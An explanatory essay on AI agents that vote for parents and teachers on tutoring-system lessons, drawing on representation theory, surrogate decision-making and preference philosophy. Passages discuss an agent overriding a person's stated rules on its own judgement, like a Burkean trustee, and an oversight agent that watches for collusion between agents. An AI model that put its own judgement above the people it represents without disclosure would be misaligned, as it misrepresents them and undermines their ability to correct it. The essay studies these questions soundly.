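# Can AI agents be trusted to express the values of the people they represent?

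## What is a stakeholder-representing agent?

A stakeholder-representing agent, or stakeholder agent for short, is an AI program that evaluates options, votes or speaks on behalf of a person or group affected by a decision. Recent designs use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, so the agents can take instructions in ordinary language. A parent could tell the agent in a few sentences what matters at home, and the agent would answer for the parent whenever a school or educational software had a choice to make. The parent, teacher or student the agent speaks for is called the represented person. The profile is the stored record (written rules, interview notes, survey answers, past behaviour) that the agent uses to work out what that person would say.

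Much of the thinking about these agents concerns intelligent tutoring systems, which teach one student at a time and choose each exercise or explanation based on how the student is doing. Parents, teachers, schools and education authorities all have a stake in these many small choices, but the system cannot consult them all before each one. The agents already common in tutoring software help to teach rather than represent these stakeholders. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2026) describes instructors, guides, teaching assistants and artificial classmates. The adults around the student still largely have to represent themselves. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of 53 studies, found that language models in family education left parents responsible for much of the supervision and correction.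 A stakeholder agent would take over some of that supervision. Whether it would supervise as they would depends on whether a program can express a particular person's values.

### The Advisory Governance Layer

In *Multi-Stakeholder Alignment in LLM-Powered Collaborative AI Systems*, Uchoa, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro give a detailed proposal for an Advisory Governance Layer in education. The layer is extra software that comments on an existing tutoring system's choices without altering how the system teaches.

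The tutoring system first draws up a set of candidates, such as three possible lessons, and sends them to the stakeholder agents, one each for the student, the parent, the teacher, the institution and the regulator. Each agent privately checks the candidates against a store of rules that the others can't see. It returns a vote (approve, reject, or approve on conditions) with a confidence score and an opaque justification, a reference number that doesn't reveal the rule behind the vote. So a family could have an objection counted without telling the school what the objection is.

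A negotiation agent then collects the votes but has no access to anyone's rules. It settles conflicts with an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several agents' votes or statements into one decision. The school chooses whether to use a strict order of rank, a weighted vote or a search for consensus. Under a strict order of rank, a regulator's rejection overrides a teacher's conditional approval, regardless of either person's reasons. The negotiation agent passes a single recommendation to the tutoring system, which may follow or ignore it.

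Two more agents monitor the process. An audit agent records every vote and outcome, later checks the record for discriminatory or malicious rules, and writes explanations tailored to different readers. An oversight agent reviews the accumulated decisions for gradual trends that no single decision would reveal, such as growing bias, collusion between agents, or people no longer reading their alerts.

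Uchoa and colleagues deliberately made the layer advisory, so the tutoring system can still choose well when an agent misjudges a lesson and gives bad advice. But this also limits what a parent gains from a good agent. Even a perfect agent can only get the parent's views heard, and if the agent stops working, the system goes ahead with whatever votes it has.

Parents and teachers write their rules as ordinary sentences. A language model sorts these into four kinds that differ considerably in force.

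| Kind of rule | Example from the proposal | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | "Students under 13 cannot access social media features" | Works as pass or fail; any violation produces a vote to reject |
| Soft preference | "Minimize screen time before 6 PM" | Carries a weight in a score; a violation triggers an alert but blocks nothing |
| Temporal rule | "No homework assignments after 8 PM on weekdays" | Makes the agent check the time, the date or the order of topics |
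| Hierarchical rule | "Teacher pedagogical decisions supersede student convenience preferences" | Settles which rule prevails when two conflict |

This sorting could surprise the people who wrote the sentences. The model finds hard constraints by looking for words such as "must", "never" and "required". So a parent who writes "never" in irritation creates a rule that forces a rejection, while one who writes "where possible" creates a preference that is weighted and added to others. The boundaries between the kinds are also unclear. The screen-time and homework rules both name an hour of the day, yet the first counts as a soft preference and the second as a temporal rule, and another model could easily classify them differently.

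Uchoa and colleagues say that the architecture is conceptual and that they have not yet tested its claims in a simulation, a prototype or a study with users. They also concede that an AI may have trouble interpreting the softer rules accurately, and that people may have to keep checking its interpretations.

### From a parent's concern to a vote

The screen-time rule is a good test of the design because it is so ordinary. Imagine a mother, Marta, whose twelve-year-old son Leo spends his afternoons alone watching videos. She wants him to see other people and get outdoors before the evening. When the school installs the new system and asks for her rules, she writes that it should minimise screen time before 6 pm. The rule is a good one for the afternoons she has in mind, but it is already a stand-in for what she wants, because it covers only screen time and not company or time outdoors.

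The system stores her sentence word for word, along with structured information about how much authority the rule has, when it is valid, which areas it affects and which other rules it yields to. The attributes that Uchoa and colleagues list do not include her reason for the rule, although each later revision would include a note on why the rule changed. At some point in this step, the software also has to infer a weight for the rule from Marta's phrasing, because she never gave a number.

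Some weeks later, the tutoring system suggests a science project, with a printed worksheet as the alternative. For the project, Leo would measure rainfall in the garden and compare his readings over video with a class in another country, at half past four because of the time difference. Marta would be delighted with the project. But the video session needs a screen and starts before six, and her agent has one rule about screens before six.

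The proposal lets each installation set its own scoring thresholds, so the numbers here are invented too. Suppose the agent rates each option from 0 to 1 for its fit with each rule, takes the average, and rejects anything below 0.4. If the profile contains only the screen time rule, the project scores 0.1, the worksheet scores 1, and the agent votes against the project. Now suppose Marta had also written that Leo should spend time with other children, and the two rules had equal weight. The project might get 1 on the second rule and the worksheet 0. The project would then average 0.55, slightly ahead of the worksheet's 0.5. The agent's arithmetic was correct the first time, but the profile was missing a rule.

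The rejection goes out with its reference number and probably a high confidence score, because half past four is clearly earlier than six. But the score measures confidence that the rule applies, which Marta would accept, while disputing that it matters here. A human chair who saw the words "screen time" next to a rain gauge and a class full of children might have stopped to ask. The negotiation agent receives neither piece of information, because the privacy that shields a family's reasons from the school also hides a misapplied rule from the one component in a position to question it. If the school ranks parents above students, the agent will recommend the worksheet. The tutoring system can still overrule that recommendation and offer the project. Leo would then get what his mother would have wanted, but she would receive an alert that the software had broken her rule.

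Representation can fail, then, when a person puts a concern into words, when the software turns those words into a stored rule with a weight, when the agent applies the rule to a case nobody foresaw, and when the vote leaves out the reasons. Each of these can produce a proxy-preference failure, in which the agent acts on a stand-in for the person's preference (a rule, a prediction, a group average) that differs from the preference itself. If Marta's agent had stated her view correctly and the teacher's agent had prevailed, Marta would have lost the argument without being misrepresented.

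The two watching agents would probably not notice the mistake. The audit agent looks for unethical rules and the oversight agent for drift and collusion, but neither compares a vote with what the represented person thinks. The record would show a legitimate rule, correctly applied. Marta can still catch the mistake herself, because she receives an explanation and can object, ask for an override or rewrite the rule. That works if she reads the explanation, but Uchoa and colleagues worry that frequent alerts will wear people out. They also suggest that agents save time by reusing recent evaluations and computing likely ones in advance. One wrong reading could then decide many similar cases before Marta read the first explanation.

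### Can people write their values down as rules?

*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) argues that designs of this kind assume people can articulate their values cleanly as static policies. It also argues that too little research has studied how to draw those values out of people, check them and refine them.

"Static" is a little harsh, since the Advisory Governance Layer keeps successive versions of every rule, and its designers list tools that would let a model draft rules for people to correct and approve as an open problem. "Cleanly" is more of a problem. Marta's rule had not gone out of date. She would have signed it again on the morning of the rainfall project, and being able to update rules does not help someone who doesn't know that one needs updating.

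The alternative that Forster and colleagues sketch only partly avoids the objection. In their framework, the user talks with an agent, which can refine a request over several turns. Everybody else's values are collected beforehand, from existing research, surveys, interviews or design workshops. In their education example, the student is the user and a separate agent represents the family's requirements, so Marta would again have spoken in advance and in general terms. A good interviewer would no doubt have learned more from her than a form did, but their framework is as untested as the one they criticise.

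Written rules do have the advantage that Marta can read hers and see what her agent will go by. An agent that inferred her wishes from months of conversation might have got the rainfall project right, but if it got the next case wrong, she might have had a much harder time working out why.

### Agents for a role, agents for a person

The phrase "parent agent" can mean two different things. A role agent works from a description of a position, such as a parent who worries about screen time, and says what someone in that position might say. A personal agent works from the profile of one actual parent. Uchoa and colleagues allow for both, since their stakeholder agents may be built-in components or may relay the votes of outside assistants that families use. In practice the two overlap. Marta's profile, for example, contains only one line, about screens. If the tutoring system proposes a unit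 on the history of a war, her profile gives the agent no guidance. Unless the agent abstains, it will presumably vote in her name based on the language model's general notion of what parents like.

Role agents can represent institutions more easily than individuals. A regulator's published rule is close to the regulator's position, so an agent that applies the text competently does most of what representing the regulator requires. A parent's rule is better understood as a clue to what the parent cares about. An architecture built around stored rules may therefore work much better for representing a regulator than a parent.

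Researchers also build agents that imitate students and teachers without acting on behalf of any of them. *AgentSchool* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated school as a "wind tunnel" for testing educational ideas before they reach real children. Each student agent has an explicit map of its knowledge and misconceptions, and the teacher agents plan and adapt lessons. Some simulators do draw on individuals. *Edu-Theater* (2026) mentions two, EduAgent and Agent4Edu, that encode personalised learner profiles. Simulation therefore differs from representation in how people use the output, since a personal profile can serve either purpose.

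Whether a simulation succeeds depends on what it is used for. Ye and colleagues distinguish three ways a simulator might succeed: its dialogue might sound believable, the process behind the dialogue might match what theories of learning describe, and the simulation might help people reason about policies that do not yet exist. A simulated class could do all three even if none of its members matched the views of any real child, but an agent that votes in a child's name would fail completely if it did not match that child's views.

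The experiments closest to the Advisory Governance Layer have so far used roles and invented people. A 2026 follow-up by the Rio de Janeiro group compared a language model acting as mediator with a numerical method of combining preferences. According to Forster and colleagues, mediation could favour marginalised groups, while the numerical method tended to maximise overall benefit, though the comparison covered only one such method. The preferences belonged to stakeholder archetypes that the researchers generated with persona prompts. In *LLM Agent Collaboration for Educational Strategy Design* (2025), specialised agents draft recommendations. A moderator converts these into numerical representations of their meaning, merges them into a consensus and returns it to the agents for another round. The paper illustrates the process with a simulated case from secondary education.

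*Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports a larger experiment. Four specialised tutor agents proposed, criticised, revised and voted under four voting methods. The experiment compared them with a single tutor and collected 1,200 interactions with simulated students. The agents represent teaching functions, so there is no person whose opinion they could get wrong. The experiment is therefore relevant to how agents might coordinate, but it doesn't test whether any of them could speak for Marta.

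Uchoa and colleagues plan to run studies with real parents, teachers and students after simulations and a prototype. Those studies would measure trust, mental effort and perceived fairness. A parent could rate the system well on all three without learning whether her agent voted as she would have.

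## What counts as representing someone faithfully?

People spoke for one another in parliaments and hospitals long before software did, and the theorists who study those settings disagree about what a representative owes the person they represent. Some would want Marta's agent to vote as she would have, which is the obvious test, while others would want it to act in her interests, even where she would have chosen differently.

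### Delegates and trustees

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as making someone "present again". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she found four views of what this involves, and people who hold different views will judge the same representative differently.

The formalistic view concerns how a representative gets the position (authorisation) and how the people represented can punish the representative or get a response (accountability). Marta authorised her agent when she gave the school her rules, and she holds it to account when she reads its explanations and rewrites the rules. An agent could meet both conditions and still vote badly, or vote well without her permission. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes punishing representatives from requiring them to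 explain what they did and why. Explanation is more useful for holding software to account. A politician who fears losing a seat may behave better, but there is little reason to expect a rule-checking program to vote more carefully because Marta might switch it off.

On the symbolic view, a representative does well if people accept them as standing for the group. On the descriptive view, a representative does well if they resemble the group, for example by sharing its interests or experiences. On the substantive view, a representative does well if their actions on the group's behalf serve its interests. Marta could happily accept an agent that kept voting against her interests, so it matters which view a school has in mind when it calls an agent representative.

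Even people who agree on the substantive view disagree about how much freedom the representative should have. A delegate says what the represented person would say, while a trustee uses their own judgement about what is best for that person. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given after he had won a seat in Parliament and a colleague had spoken in favour of binding instructions from voters. Burke accepts that voters' wishes should have great weight with their member, but says that a member who gives up his own judgement to please them betrays them.

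Burke's reasons apply only partly to an agent like Marta's. He says that Parliament is a deliberative assembly with a single interest, the whole nation's, and not a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests. The Advisory Governance Layer is much more like the meeting of ambassadors. Each agent speaks for one party, so if Marta's agent voted for the general good, nobody would argue for her side. Burke also concedes that if government were purely a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. Much of what parents decide, such as how competitive a childhood should be, is at least partly a matter of will.

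His complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. He says binding instructions put the decision before the discussion and leave it to people who may be three hundred miles from the arguments. Marta, too, wrote her rule weeks before anyone proposed the rainfall project. This is a good reason to let her agent consider new facts, but it could do so by applying her reasons to them rather than its own idea of a good afternoon for Leo.

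In the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld's view, the terms "delegate" and "trustee" combine several choices: whether a representative aims at the good of everyone or of one group, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how far the representative responds to sanctions. An agent could therefore aim only at Marta's good, like a delegate, while relying on a language model's judgement about what that good is. Experiments can test how a model's judgement compares with what people say they want.

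Pitkin thought both sides were partly right. A representative should act in the person's interest, but in a way the person does not object to, and any lasting conflict between the two needs explaining. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* criticizes her for never specifying how to identify someone's real interests, and for falling back on judging representatives by their reasons for disobeying. Judging Marta's agent by its reasons would still be an improvement, since the negotiator currently receives only a reference number in place of them. Burke's reasons did not persuade his own voters. An editor's note to his speech records that he acted against their wishes, could not have won in 1780, and withdrew to a safe seat that a patron gave him.

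### Patients who cannot decide

Doctors and families face a similar choice when a surrogate must decide for a patient who can no longer make decisions. The surrogate can follow the standard of substituted judgement, which means trying to work out what the patient would have wanted in the circumstances, or the standard of best interests, which means choosing what would be good for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* bases substituted judgement on respect for autonomy and best interests on beneficence, the principle of doing people good.

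Under the usual legal view, a surrogate should first follow the patient's written instructions, if there are any. If there are none, the surrogate should work out what the patient would have decided, based on the patient's past choices and values. If too little is known about these, or the patient has never been able to make such decisions, the surrogate should act in the patient's best interests.

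Children fall into that last group, so under the ranking an agent for Leo would serve his best interests. These can go beyond generic goods such as comfort and safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a child who cannot weigh a complicated choice may still care deeply about painting or particular people, and that a surrogate should take this seriously without treating it as decisive.

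Marta's profile resembles the written instructions a patient leaves in advance. But a surrogate guesses because the patient cannot answer, while Marta's agent could reach her at work by phone. It guesses to save her time, which is a much weaker excuse for getting it wrong.

*Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces the substituted judgement standard to English cases about money. Courts could once spend an incompetent person's property only for that person's benefit. In an 1815 case, this rule was an obstacle to giving money to relatives in need, even though the owner would clearly have wanted them to have it. The courts therefore began to consider what the owner would have wanted. Modern courts and doctors usually take the standard to mean making the decision the patient would have made.

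Phillips and Wendler think choosing what the patient would have chosen is a useful rule of thumb for surrogates but a bad definition. Suppose an unconscious patient had always been poor at judging probabilities. A surrogate who deliberately misjudged the risks in the same way would reproduce the patient's choice without respecting his autonomy. Or suppose a patient who avoided needles all his life now needs intravenous antibiotics, which he would have refused. Whether his surrogate should refuse them depends on whether he avoided needles because he valued a life without them or the avoidance had some other cause. Phillips and Wendler want surrogates to choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued.

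They also discuss an objection to copying a patient's choices even when she makes no mistakes. What she would do herself can differ from what she would want someone else to do for her. For example, a patient who would have had her own ventilator switched off might rather stay on it than leave a relative with the guilt of deciding.

An agent that followed this approach could approve the rainfall project, breaking Marta's rule on the basis of her own reasons. It would have less freedom than Burke wanted, because it would still have to serve her values. But a surrogate can describe almost any override this way. Someone who thinks antibiotics are sensible will find it easy to conclude that the patient never really valued a life without needles. An agent would need good evidence of Marta's reasons before departing from her words, and the proposed profile has no field for reasons.

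The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants decision-making law to replace best interests with "the best interpretation of will and preferences". In *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, Skowron (2019) objects to treating the best interpretation as simply the most accurate one. If he is right, even a perfect prediction of Marta's answers would leave some judgement about how to act on them.

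### A definition based on outcomes

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines faithful representation precisely enough to calculate with. It treats a group decision as a series of turns. At each turn, the participants see the situation so far, x, and each says something, u. A procedure, τ, converts what they said into the next situation. The final situation is the outcome, ω, and each participant receives a payoff, g(ω), a number for how much they like the outcome.

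In slightly simplified notation, let P(u | x) be the probability that the person says u in situation x, and let A(u | x) be the probability that the agent does. The agent is a clone if

A(u | x) = P(u | x) for every x and every u.

This is the most extreme form of Pitkin's resemblance. Jarrett and colleagues use it as a training goal but argue that it is both too strong and too weak as a test of representation.

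The clone standard is too strong because much of what people say makes no difference to the decision. An agent that wrote "children" wherever Marta writes "kids" would fail as a clone, even though the difference wouldn't change any lesson. The standard is also too weak because small mismatches can grow over several turns. A slightly wrong opinion leads to a slightly wrong draft, which the agent then comments on, and so on.

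The second complaint applies to near-clones, the only kind anyone is likely to build, but not to exact clones. A score for how closely an agent's words match a person's does not show whether the mismatches occur where they matter. An exact clone avoids this problem because its probabilities are identical to the person's in every situation, so its chances of producing each outcome are also identical. Jarrett and colleagues prove that every clone meets their definition.

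Their alternative is to compare what happens at the end. An agent represents the person if

E[g(ω) | A, τ] = E[g(ω) | P, τ] for every τ in T and every g in G.

E stands for the expected value, an average over everything that depends on chance. T is a family of procedures and G is a family of ways to value outcomes. So the agent may say anything, as long as everyone in the group has the same expected payoff as if the person had taken part. Jarrett and colleagues also consider an intermediate definition, under which the agent's words must have the same effect as the person's at each turn, but they reject it as still too demanding.

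No real agent will achieve exact equality, so they measure the largest gap between the two sides across all procedures in T and payoffs in G. They call this number "representativity", which is confusing because zero is a perfect score and higher numbers are worse.

Improvements also widen the gap, so they count as failures. If an agent got Marta a better lesson than she would have got herself, it would change her payoff and score worse than an agent that repeated her mistake. A surrogate who accepted the antibiotics would fail for the same reason. The definition therefore matches the delegate view of representation and the literal reading of substituted judgement that Phillips and Wendler reject.

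### Three lessons and a vote

Suppose that every week for twenty weeks the tutoring system offers Leo a project, a reading or a worksheet. Three agents, representing Leo, Marta and the teacher, vote on the lesson, and the option with two votes wins. Marta would vote for the project every time, because she values it at 1, the reading at 0.5 and the worksheet at 0.

In eighteen of the weeks, the agents for Leo and the teacher choose the same lesson, so Marta's vote cannot affect the result. In the other two weeks, Leo's agent chooses the project and the teacher's agent chooses the worksheet, so Marta's agent decides. The table compares three agents she might have. Every wrong vote they cast is for the worksheet.

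| Marta's agent | Votes that match hers | Weeks in which the lesson changes | Her average loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always votes for the project, but words its reasons differently | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets her vote wrong only in the two weeks when it decides | 18 of 20 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Gets her vote wrong in every week except those two | 2 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the top row might write that "the parent values outdoor activity and contact with peers", where Marta would have told them to get him out of the house. It is a good representative even though it is a poor clone of her. The agent in the middle row is right 90% of the time, which would look respectable in most evaluations, yet it loses both of the decisions Marta could have influenced. These two cases are a good reason to look at outcomes.

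The agent in the bottom row is a problem for the same argument. It misstates Marta's view in eighteen weeks out of twenty, yet under this voting rule it does as well as the agent that is always right.

Averages can hide mistakes too. Suppose Marta's own vote would have led to the reading, which is worth 0.5 to her. If her agent's vote were equally likely to lead to the project or the worksheet, her expected payoff would be the same, but she would never get the reading. Testing more payoff functions, such as one that gives 1 to the reading and 0 to everything else, would expose this mistake.

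### The DeepMind experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tried out their definition on data from 1,662 written discussions of divisive political questions in the United Kingdom, with 2,290 participants. In each discussion, three to five people wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that the group might accept. Each person critiqued the draft without seeing the others' critiques, and the mediator then revised it.

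The agents took over only the critique. The researchers trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), to reproduce the critiques that participants had written. They then tested the models on 330 episodes with 462 other people, whose writing they had used to decide when to stop training but not to fit the models.

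Each model received the draft, the person's opinion on the question under discussion, and the same person's opinions and critiques on other questions. A version that received demographic details instead of those other opinions and critiques did much worse. Marta's agent would have a harder job because it must vote on lessons she has never heard of and has expressed no opinion about.

The researchers estimated payoffs with another 1-billion-parameter model, which predicted how much each participant would agree with the revised statement. The estimated payoffs fell significantly when critiques from the untrained models replaced one person's critique or the whole group's, but fell little or not at all when the critiques came from the trained models.

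A much larger language model also compared the new statements with the originals, and on this comparison the number of people replaced mattered more. When the agents replaced one randomly chosen participant, all the models scored about the same, and even the untrained 1-billion-parameter model was only 13% below the ceiling. When they replaced everyone, that model was 30% below the ceiling, and the trained 30-billion-parameter model did notably better than the rest. Jarrett and colleagues think replacing one person had little effect because of the mediator, which they had seen disregard critiques that were out of line with the others.

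So a good result for a single agent could mean that the agent wrote what the person would have written, or that the person's critique would not have changed the mediator's statement anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The trained 30-billion-parameter model kept the worry in its critique, while the trained 1-billion-parameter model agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. If the worry would not have affected the mediator's statement, both critiques could have led to the same result, and by the outcome standard they would have represented the participant equally well.

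The experiment shows that training helps a model stand in for people at one step of one procedure, but not that those people would have endorsed the model as their representative. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling anything a representative, and that their payoff model is only a proxy for it. They built the agents to simulate discussions and improve decision procedures, and do not recommend them as substitutes for accountable people. They also used only one mediator and one payoff model, whereas their definition takes the worst case across whole families of both.

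### People who would have lost anyway

Misstating someone's vote matters even if the vote was going to lose, partly because a representative does two things at once. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (Fossen, 2019) distinguishes acting for someone from portraying someone as something. When Marta's agent votes for a worksheet, it acts for her and also portrays her as a mother who prefers worksheets. Equal payoffs show that the action did no harm, but not that the portrayal was accurate.

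An inaccurate portrayal can do harm later. If a school reviewed a term's votes to find out what families want, it would conclude that Marta had asked for eighteen worksheets. Parents with unusual views lose most of their votes whatever their agents do, so a test based on outcomes is least likely to detect when their agents misrepresent them. An accurate record also matters most to these parents, because it may be the only thing they get from voting.

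Jarrett and colleagues can reasonably reply that equality must hold for every procedure in T. If T also includes a procedure in which Marta's vote alone decides, the agent in the bottom row of the table fails badly. It gets her the wrong lesson in eighteen weeks out of twenty, and her average loss rises from 0 to 0.9. A mediator that gave weight to outliers would likewise reveal the failure to represent the person worried about the wealth tax.

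But the reply is hard to put into practice. A school runs only one procedure, so to find out how an agent would do under the others, it would have to simulate them, including how everyone else would behave. Someone must also choose which procedures belong in T. Since an agent's score is its worst result across T, including one far-fetched procedure could give a low score to an agent that would serve Marta well under any rule her school might adopt.

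Enlarging the family T also brings back the requirement that the agent be a clone. If T includes a mediator that gives more weight to forceful prose, Marta's exact wording affects the outcome, and an agent that tones her down is no longer equivalent. The same happens if the outcome includes the written record and Marta cares how it portrays her. The paper's proof that an agent can be equivalent without being a clone applies only when some feature of what people say never affects payoffs under any procedure in T.

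Schools may be able to avoid most of this work. Jarrett and colleagues turned to outcomes because substance can't be cleanly separated from style in a written critique. If it could, they say, matching the substance would be enough. The Advisory Governance Layer largely makes that separation already, because its negotiator receives each agent's vote but not its prose. A school could compare all of the votes Marta's agent casts, including the losing ones, with her own, and separately record how often a mistake changed the lesson. Marta would have to give her own answers for at least a sample of lessons before seeing how her agent had voted.

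## Should the agent express what people say they want or what they would want on reflection?

Comparing an agent's votes with the represented person's own answers assumes that those answers are the right thing to match. They often are, but people also say they want things they never choose, and make choices they would give up after a little thought. An agent that knows both what a person says and what they do has to follow one of them, or guess what the person would want on reflection.

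Leo's science teacher, Ruth, tells the school that she values project work, yet she set drills in seventeen of her last twenty lessons. If a colleague went through the term with her, she would say that a good project takes three hours to prepare, a drill takes ten minutes, and she almost never has three hours. Projects are her stated preference (what she says she wants), while drills are her revealed preference (what her choices suggest she wants). Her considered preference (what she wants or would want after adequate information and reflection) depends on the lesson. In a busy week she would rather set a drill than build a project herself, but she would gladly teach a project that arrived ready to use.

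Now suppose the tutoring system offers her class a drill or a project, and her agent votes for her.

| What the agent goes by | Vote if Ruth must prepare the project | Vote if the project arrives ready |
|---|---|---|
| What she says | Project | Project |
| What she has done | Drill | Drill |
| What she would conclude on reflection | Drill | Project |

An agent that did what Ruth says she wants would commit her to evenings of work she has no time for, but one that copied her behaviour would turn down the ready-made project, although she has never turned one down herself. Each time she set a drill, the alternative would have taken her almost three more hours, so her past choices are weak evidence of what she would choose if both options took the same amount of work.

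Reflection looks like the obvious guide in the table only because the example stipulates what Ruth would conclude. A real agent would have to guess, and Ruth herself might guess wrong. Perhaps she avoids projects because they are noisy and hard to mark, but can only admit to lacking time. More thinking might not reveal this, but a month of using ready-made projects probably would.

### Preferences that change with the question or the circumstances

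People sometimes have no settled preference for an agent to find. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payout. One bet gave a very good chance of a small win, the other a smaller chance of a big one. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. A common explanation is that people partly construct their preferences while answering, and that naming a price draws more attention to the size of the prize than choosing does.

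A school's sign-up form could have the same effect on Ruth. She will think about Thursday if the form asks whether she wants a project or a drill that day, but if it asks her to rate what each contributes to a scientific education, she will think about education and rate projects higher. She could state both preferences on the same day, so her profile should record the question along with each answer. When two answers conflict, the agent has a good reason to ask again, with the wording closest to the decision it faces.

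Preferences also adjust to what people can get. The political theorist Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to want very little, and that a measure of welfare based on satisfied desires would then rate them as doing well.

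After ten years without preparation time, Ruth might say that she isn't really a projects person. Her words would match her behaviour, so her agent would vote for drills with high confidence. But an agent that looked for adapted preferences could use the idea to overrule anyone who is content with little. Ruth may simply have learned that drills work. The best way to tell would be to give her the time back and see whether she started wanting projects again. If she did, she had probably adapted to her timetable. Otherwise, her preference for drills probably came from what she had learned in the classroom.

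People can also want things they wish they didn't want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. His best-known example is an addict who wants the drug and wants not to want it. On Sunday evening Ruth wants to set a drill and go to bed, but she wishes she wanted to plan a project. An agent might follow the wish, since it reflects the kind of teacher she would like to be.

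But second-order desires can also have dubious origins. Joe Carlsmith's philosophical essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes a woman, Betty, who feels passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. Likewise, if Ruth's wish came from wanting to impress a head teacher who loves projects, she might drop it as soon as she noticed.

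The economist John Harsanyi thought social policy should correct for mistakes like these. He distinguished between a person's manifest and true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Ruth's case shows that people's words and behaviour can differ without such a mistake. Given the hours she has, setting a drill may be her true preference too. Her agent would be wrong to treat a choice she made under pressure as a general liking for drills.

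### Asking an ideal adviser

Philosophers have used the same idea to say what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) thinks it appeals to two intuitions, roughly that what is good for a person should have some connection to what motivates her, and that she can be ignorant of what is good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. Conversely, someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still benefit from trying it.

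The accounts begin with what Ruth would want if she had full information about her options, including a vivid sense of what it would be like to live with each, and if any errors in her reasoning were corrected. The philosopher Richard Brandt's account, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), more or less ends there. He held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

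Peter Railton, another philosopher, added a step. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) summarizes his view as follows: something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. So the informed Ruth advises the actual Ruth. This matters because their needs differ. The informed Ruth has no use for a training course on project work, since she already knows everything in it, but she might well want the actual Ruth to take it.

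Her advice on lessons could be specific, because she knows what Leo's class would remember in a year and how much each project would burden Ruth at home. She might want Ruth to teach two ready-made projects a term and stop feeling guilty about the drills. That might be excellent advice, but Ruth has never said it or acted on it, so an agent that voted this way would have very little evidence to show her.

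The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks desires make things good should prefer imaginary desires to real ones. In his analogy, as Sobel retells it, people replace a watch's battery because the watch is meant to track the time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a new battery could not make the reading more accurate. Enoch concluded that most people who idealise desires have no good reason to, unless they think there is an independent truth about what is good for the person.

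Sobel replies that the idealisation corrects the person's picture of the option. If Ruth wants a project only because she falsely imagines a quiet, absorbed class, then in a sense she doesn't want the project as it really is. He compares idealisation to a careful ice cream tasting, where the organisers can cleanse people's palates and vary the order of the flavours without having decided which flavour ought to win.

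This suggests that a stakeholder agent may correct Ruth's picture of a lesson but should then let her preferences decide. If it keeps improving its imagined version of Ruth until she picks the lesson the agent thinks best, it has become a trustee of the kind Burke defended, and it should say so.

The limit is harder to apply than it sounds, because many conflicts do not come from factual mistakes. Carlsmith lists eight people whose attitudes might be mistaken. Only one, a man who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know it is an unconscious robot, is making a straightforward factual mistake about how to get what he wants. Another has three moral intuitions that cannot all be true, and a third feels a sadistic desire she wishes she didn't feel. To work out what they would want on reflection, someone has to decide which of their attitudes to keep, and more facts about the world may not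 settle that.

### Could one adviser understand every option?

The ideal adviser needs what Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls a bird's-eye point of view, from which a person could see all her possible lives and know what living them would be like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach was unworkable. He repeats one reason in a later article: nobody could perfectly forecast all their possible first kisses, because after experiencing several, the adviser could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone.

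*Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs Sobel's argument. If the adviser doesn't live the possible lives, it may miss information that only experience provides. If it lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how it experiences the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it might reach different verdicts at different times, which would then have to be combined.

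Rosati had a related worry about the adviser's personality, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Someone who chooses liquorice ice cream over peach keeps the same tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either. Murphy (1999) quotes a similar point from Sobel, that the limits idealisation removes help shape our capacity to value things at all.

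Ruth would face a mild version of this problem. If she had taught through projects for ten years, she might enjoy a noisy room that now exhausts her. It isn't obvious whether her adviser should judge Thursday's lesson by how she reacts to noise now or by how she would react after those ten years.

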